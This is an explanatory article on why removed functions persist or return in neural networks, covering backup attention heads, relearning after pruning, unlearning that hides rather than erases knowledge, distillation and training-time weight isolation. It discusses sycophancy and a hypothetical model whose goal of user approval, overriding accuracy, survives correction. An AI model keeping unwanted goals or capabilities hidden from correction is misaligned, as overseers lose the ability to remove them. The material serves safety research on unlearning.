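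When a part is removed but its function persists or returns, another part may already be able to do the job, as backup heads can. Alternatively, traces of the function may survive in the weights even though the model no longer uses them, or the function may be gone until further training rebuilds it. Different evidence points to each explanation.

| Explanation | Does the function need training to return? | Evidence for it |
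|---|---|---|
| Another part covers for the loss | No | Removing both parts does more damage than the separate removals added together |
| Traces survive | Often | The function returns after training on data that doesn't teach it, but a model that never had the function doesn't gain it |
| Training rebuilds the function | Yes | A model that never had the function learns it about as well from the same data |

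More than one explanation can apply to the same model, and many experiments can't separate them.

### Single and joint removal in frozen models

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) compared removing attention heads one at a time with removing them together in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They showed each model an object in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, and asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They kept only the images for which the model gave the usual colour ("red") in answer to this question and the pictured colour ("blue") when asked about the image. Then they zeroed the heads that seemed to support the answer from memory. The same procedure could test the removal of an unwanted ability, though recalling an object's usual colour is not normally one.

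In Qwen-VL 7B, zeroing all 21 of these heads changed the answer for 145 of 212 images. For 85.5% of those 145 images, zeroing a single head was never enough to change the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, which had eight such heads, the corresponding share was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

Other measurements by Lietzow and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for the resistant images than the compensation they describe. Zeroing one head still lowered the remembered answer's margin by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, but an answer changes only when its margin falls below zero. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 2 logits and five independent heads contribute 0.5 each. Removing one leaves a lead of 1.5, while removing all five leaves −0.5 and changes the answer. This image would count towards the 85.5% even though no head compensated for another. To find backups, the researchers would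 need to compare the fall in the margin when all the heads are removed with the sum of the falls when each is removed alone.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, did compare the damage from removing heads together with the sum of the damage from removing each alone, but they misread the result. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, in Gemma-2-9B. They used prompts to give the model different sycophantic personas, one of which agreed out of warmth. They zeroed heads separately and in pairs, and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The table shows some results for the warm persona.

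| Heads | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Joint effect / sum | Jain and colleagues' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.3 and 22.9 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | Synergistic |
| 22.9 and 26.6 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | Synergistic |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | Redundant |
| 18.5 and 22.3 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | Redundant |

When one head can back up another, removing both does more damage than the sum of removing each alone. The high-ratio pairs would therefore be better candidates for backups than the low-ratio pairs, whose heads Jain and colleagues call backups that can substitute for one another.

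Even a high ratio isn't good evidence here, because KL divergence isn't additive. For small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the logit change. If two unrelated heads push the logits equally far in the same direction, removing both doubles the change and quadruples the divergence, which gives a ratio of 2. If they push in opposite directions, the changes cancel and the ratio is near zero. Every ratio in the table is therefore possible without any backup. Heads 22.10 and 22.11 are also in the same layer, so neither can respond to the loss of the other. Zeroing 22.11 alone had a larger effect (0.011) than zeroing both, so their effects probably partly cancel.

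KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the answers became less sycophantic. Zeroing the ten most important heads together had at most 4.4% of the effect of zeroing a whole layer. But zeroing a layer disrupts many things besides sycophancy, so this percentage is weak evidence of how much sycophancy remained.

In another experiment, Jain and colleagues added eight directions to the residual stream of a neutral model and reproduced 98% of the shift towards a flattering persona. Removing such directions from the sycophantic model had little effect, which they attribute to redundancy. However, they removed the directions only at the last token and in one layer at a time. The instruction to flatter was still in the prompt, so later heads could retrieve it again from earlier positions. The removal may therefore have had little effect because the model had a second route to the same instruction,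 rather than a spare copy of the sycophancy.

An ablation can also have no detectable effect because the ablated part never performed the function. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found a head in an image model that attended to text stamped in the corner of chest X-rays. It attended more to the corner than to the lungs in 123 of 200 images. When they painted over the text with realistic texture, the head's attention to the lungs rose by an average of 52% in those 123 images and hardly changed in the others.

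A classifier that relied on such text could fail at a hospital that labels its images differently, so Muhumuza and Kalenzi zeroed the head in a model fine-tuned to diagnose X-rays. The diagnosis changed in 4.9% of the affected images and 5.2% of the others, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.340). When they also zeroed two more heads with unusually focused attention, the figures rose to 9.8% and 11.7%, and the difference was still not significant (p = 0.532). They conclude that many components must carry the information about the text.

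The same results would appear if the classifier never used the text for its diagnosis. Painting over the text changed where the head attended, but that doesn't show that the text affects the diagnosis. The researchers could check by comparing diagnoses with and without the text painted over. If the diagnoses don't change, there is no shortcut for other components to preserve. If painting over the text still changes the diagnoses after the three heads are removed, other components must carry the cue.

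### Relearning after pruning

If a model is trained further, a function's return can have other explanations. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how distinctively they responded to place names, zeroed the top half, and retrained the models on the same task. The table gives the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy and is 1 for perfect labelling. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

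| Model and neurons removed | Before | After pruning | After 2 epochs | After 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, place-name neurons | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, place-name neurons | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random neurons | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

In DistilBERT, the layer with the largest share of place-name neurons moved from layer 6 to layer 4. Neurons that began responding to place names had often responded to related words before. For example, one that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began responding to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues caution that the relationship between a neuron's old and new roles is loose.

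The retraining data contained thousands of labelled place names, so the model could have learned the concept again from scratch. The original fine-tuning took only three epochs, so recovery within two isn't remarkably fast. DistilGPT2 also recovered from random pruning, which did more damage than removing the place-name neurons. The experiment shows that training can rebuild a function in the remaining neurons, but without a comparison model that had never learned place names, it's unclear whether traces of the concept helped.

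### Hidden knowledge and lost knowledge

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model lose some knowledge or skill while keeping the rest. They usually do this with more training, for example by raising the loss on text about the unwanted subject.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates surviving traces from new learning. They collected facts that no one could guess from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and divided them into five parts. They applied unlearning to all five, retrained the model on four, and tested it on the fifth. The four parts don't contain the answers to the fifth, so any recovered answers must come from information still in the weights. Their measure is

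recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model,

with both accuracies taken on the fifth part after the same retraining. If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one scores 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. On questions with four options, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, so its recovery rate would be 31%, not zero.

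For facts learned in pretraining, every unlearning method tested that lowered accuracy on other tasks by at most 5% had a recovery rate of at least 88%. Most of the knowledge was therefore hidden rather than removed. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because a different kind of retraining might have recovered more.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, also found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored a language model's performance from before unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, a 2026 paper, points to syntax as the hidden cause of such unlearning failures.

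In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made a comparison in image classifiers that the pruning experiment lacked. After unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%, but it rose to nearly 100% when they trained the classifier only on the images it was supposed to keep. A classifier that had never seen the forgotten images stayed at 50% after the same treatment, so the retained images can't have taught the missing answers by themselves.

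A small example shows why training can hide knowledge so easily. Suppose an unwanted output y is the product of a stored fact k and a gate g that controls its use. With k = 4 and g = 0.5, y is 2. If the loss is ½y², the gradients are

for g: yk = 8

for k: yg = 1.

With a learning rate of 0.05, one step lowers g from 0.5 to 0.1 but k only from 4 to 3.95. The output falls by about 80% while the fact remains almost intact. Once the gate is closed, k receives no gradient. Later training can bring the fact back by reopening the gate. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) likewise describes backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients, as tending to disable unwanted capabilities instead of removing them.

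Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested an ideal case of unlearning. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Two models with nearly the same outputs can therefore differ in how quickly they learn an unwanted skill.

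### What relearning speed can show

If a model relearns a skill faster than a model that never had it, that suggests something useful remains, but speed doesn't directly measure how much. Deeb and Roger note that without a good baseline, nobody can tell from the number of training steps whether knowledge was hidden or gone. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) nevertheless proposes relearning speed as a measure of successful unlearning.

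Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that the amount of information a model retains does not determine how fast it relearns. In one of their examples, a model has a single weight, which starts at 0 and learns a label of +1 or −1. If each training step moves the weight halfway to its target, one step towards the label leaves it at 0.5 or −0.5. Three more steps on examples with a target of 0 shrink it to 0.0625 or −0.0625. The weight's sign still matches the label, so no information about the label has been lost. But bringing the weight within 0.1 of the label now takes four steps, compared with three before it was shrunk.

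They also construct the reverse case, a model that holds no information about the answers but learns them in one training step. So how quickly a model learns the answers depends on how its weights respond to training as well as on what information they contain.

This matters for data filtering, which keeps unwanted material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that filtering makes a model resistant to later tampering. Rosati and colleagues found that the difference in relearning speed between the paper's filtered and unfiltered models could disappear or reverse without any change in what either model computes. Filtering may still keep specific facts out of a model, but slower relearning doesn't prove that it does.

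### Remedies and their costs

When a backup can replace an unwanted component, one remedy is to remove both. Conditional co-ablation can help find heads that become more important after others are removed. But the backup name movers also seem to copy names in other text, so removing them would probably harm more than the target task. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* reports that ablating selected individual weights worked much better than ablating whole neurons, which supports removing smaller parts.

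Unlearning by training has a similar side effect. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) reports that the two methods it analyses do more damage to examples that resemble the forgotten ones. Further training on the retained examples can restore performance on them without restoring it on other questions close to the forgotten material. A model that unlearns one topic in biology might therefore get worse at neighbouring topics that nobody tested.

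Distillation targets traces of the unwanted skill left in the weights, rather than backup parts that could replace it. The developer first suppresses the skill, then trains a new network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs. Since the new network never contained the old weights, it learns only what those outputs convey. Lee and colleagues found that the new networks relearned the skill much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen it. Distillation helped less when the suppression had worked badly. For example, one unlearning method for arithmetic left the suppressed model with only 62% accuracy on the addition and subtraction it was meant to keep, compared with 80% for another method.

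Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Each weight becomes

new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old weight to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.5 give 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The damaged network then learns to imitate the suppressed one. On the language and arithmetic tasks, the strongest version matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60 to 80% of the computation. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

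Filtering the training data avoids having to remove anything from the model, but it depends on finding the unwanted material. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. It removes over 8% of the training data, so about 4.5% of the data is harmless material removed by mistake. Even a few of the hazardous documents it misses can teach the model some of the unwanted knowledge.

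Shilov and colleagues propose confining the knowledge to chosen weights during training and deleting those weights afterwards. In each layer, they reserve some attention heads and MLP neurons for the unwanted subject. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as unwanted changes only the reserved weights.
- Text labelled as safe passes through the model with the reserved weights set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
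- Text with no clear label changes all the weights in the normal way.

Labelled examples of the unwanted subject send no training signal to the rest of the network, so they can't create a backup there. Unlabelled examples still could, but in tests with Spanish as the unwanted language, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved weights. In models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge leaked into the other weights as model size increased.

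The researchers also trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to regain its original performance on the subject, compared with 13 million after a standard unlearning method. Strict filtering, which also excluded medicine, chemistry and environmental science, matched the 92 million figure. The objection to using speed as a measure applies to all three figures. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 6%, and the developer has to choose the subject before training begins.

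*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, each with its own removable weights, so one trained model can serve users with different permissions. However, deleting the reserved part may not remove every trace of a subject. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) ties a concept to chosen dimensions of a network's internal representation, but notes that the concept will probably have left a detectable imprint on the other dimensions even after those are removed.

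### Redundant copies of an unwanted goal

Backup heads might seem to make unwanted goals especially hard to remove. Suppose a model pursues users' approval at the expense of accuracy, and several of its parts carry this goal. A developer who corrected one part might leave the goal active in the others.

This is a reasonable concern about ablation, which affects only the parts the experimenter chooses. Gradient descent, by contrast, acts on every contributing part at once. Suppose n parts contribute c₁ to cₙ to the unwanted behaviour, its strength s is their sum, and the loss is ½s². The gradient for each contribution is then s, so with a learning rate of η, one step gives

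new s = (1 − nη)s.

If s is 2 and η is 0.1, a single part falls from 2 to 1.8. Four parts that contribute 0.5 each fall to 0.3 each, so their total falls from 2 to 1.2. As long as the learning rate isn't too high, active copies make the behaviour disappear faster.

A dormant backup receives no gradient at first, but it begins to receive one as training weakens the main part. In Gong and colleagues' formula for a perfect backup, the backup's gradient is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the main part's activity. When training lowers q from 1 to 0.5, this factor rises from 0 to 0.5, and training corrects the backup too. A backup that preserves a behaviour when someone ablates the main part is therefore much less likely to preserve it through continued training on the same inputs.

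The reply fails if training never penalises the behaviour. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi fine-tuned all layers of their image model on X-rays, the head still favoured the corner in 121 of the 123 affected images. They suggest that the text helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so ignoring it would not have reduced the loss. If the head hardly affects the diagnosis, as their ablations may indicate, it would also receive little gradient. Neither explanation requires a second copy. The same problem would arise if a goal affected the model's behaviour only in situations absent from training.

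Gradient descent can also stop the behaviour without removing the parts that produce it. If two parts contribute 1.5 and 0.5, reducing each by 1 brings them to 0.5 and −0.5. The total is then zero and training stops, but the first part still promotes the behaviour and the second cancels it. Weakening the second part would bring some of the behaviour back. Similarly, if training suppresses the behaviour by closing a gate, reopening the gate could restore it.

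The Korean experiment is the closest evidence. In it, the bilingual model quickly relearned Korean even after gradient descent had made its outputs almost match those of a model that never knew the language. But being able to relearn a skill such as a language is different from still pursuing a goal. Current evidence seems to give more reason to worry about incomplete training data and imperfect erasure than about spare copies of a goal.

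Researchers could test the argument by giving small models the same unwanted goal, carried by one component in some models and by several in others. They would ablate the components separately and together to confirm this difference, then train the goal away in both groups using the same examples. If redundancy protects goals, the behaviour should last longer in the models where several components carry the goal, or return more often on new kinds of input.

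### Targeting both paralogs in cancer

Joint removal has a counterpart in cancer research. Venkatesh and colleagues describe how tumour cells can often survive losing either of two paralogs but die when both stop working. VPS4A and VPS4B are one such pair, and in the team's laboratory cells, losing VPS4B raised the amount of VPS4A protein.

If a tumour has lost VPS4B, a drug would need to block only VPS4A. Healthy cells still have VPS4B, which should give them some protection. If the tumour has both genes, a treatment would have to block both proteins, and healthy cells would presumably lose that protection.

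Compensation can also help identify the target. Venkatesh and colleagues found that cells were especially likely to need at least one gene in a pair when the loss of one was associated with more of the other's protein. In a network, an increase in a head's importance after an ablation is a similar clue. But in cells, either gene can respond to the loss of the other, as with the paralogs DDX5 and DDX17, whereas in a transformer only the later of two heads can respond to the loss of the other.

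Joint removal has almost opposite aims in the two fields. A cancer treatment succeeds if the tumour cell dies, whichever of its other functions fail. A developer wants to remove one function while the rest of the network keeps working, and the same heads may serve both wanted and unwanted functions. Networks have no equivalent of a healthy cell with its own spare gene. A network that has lost both a main head and its backup can also relearn the function from later training data, whereas a dead tumour cell can't evolve a replacement.
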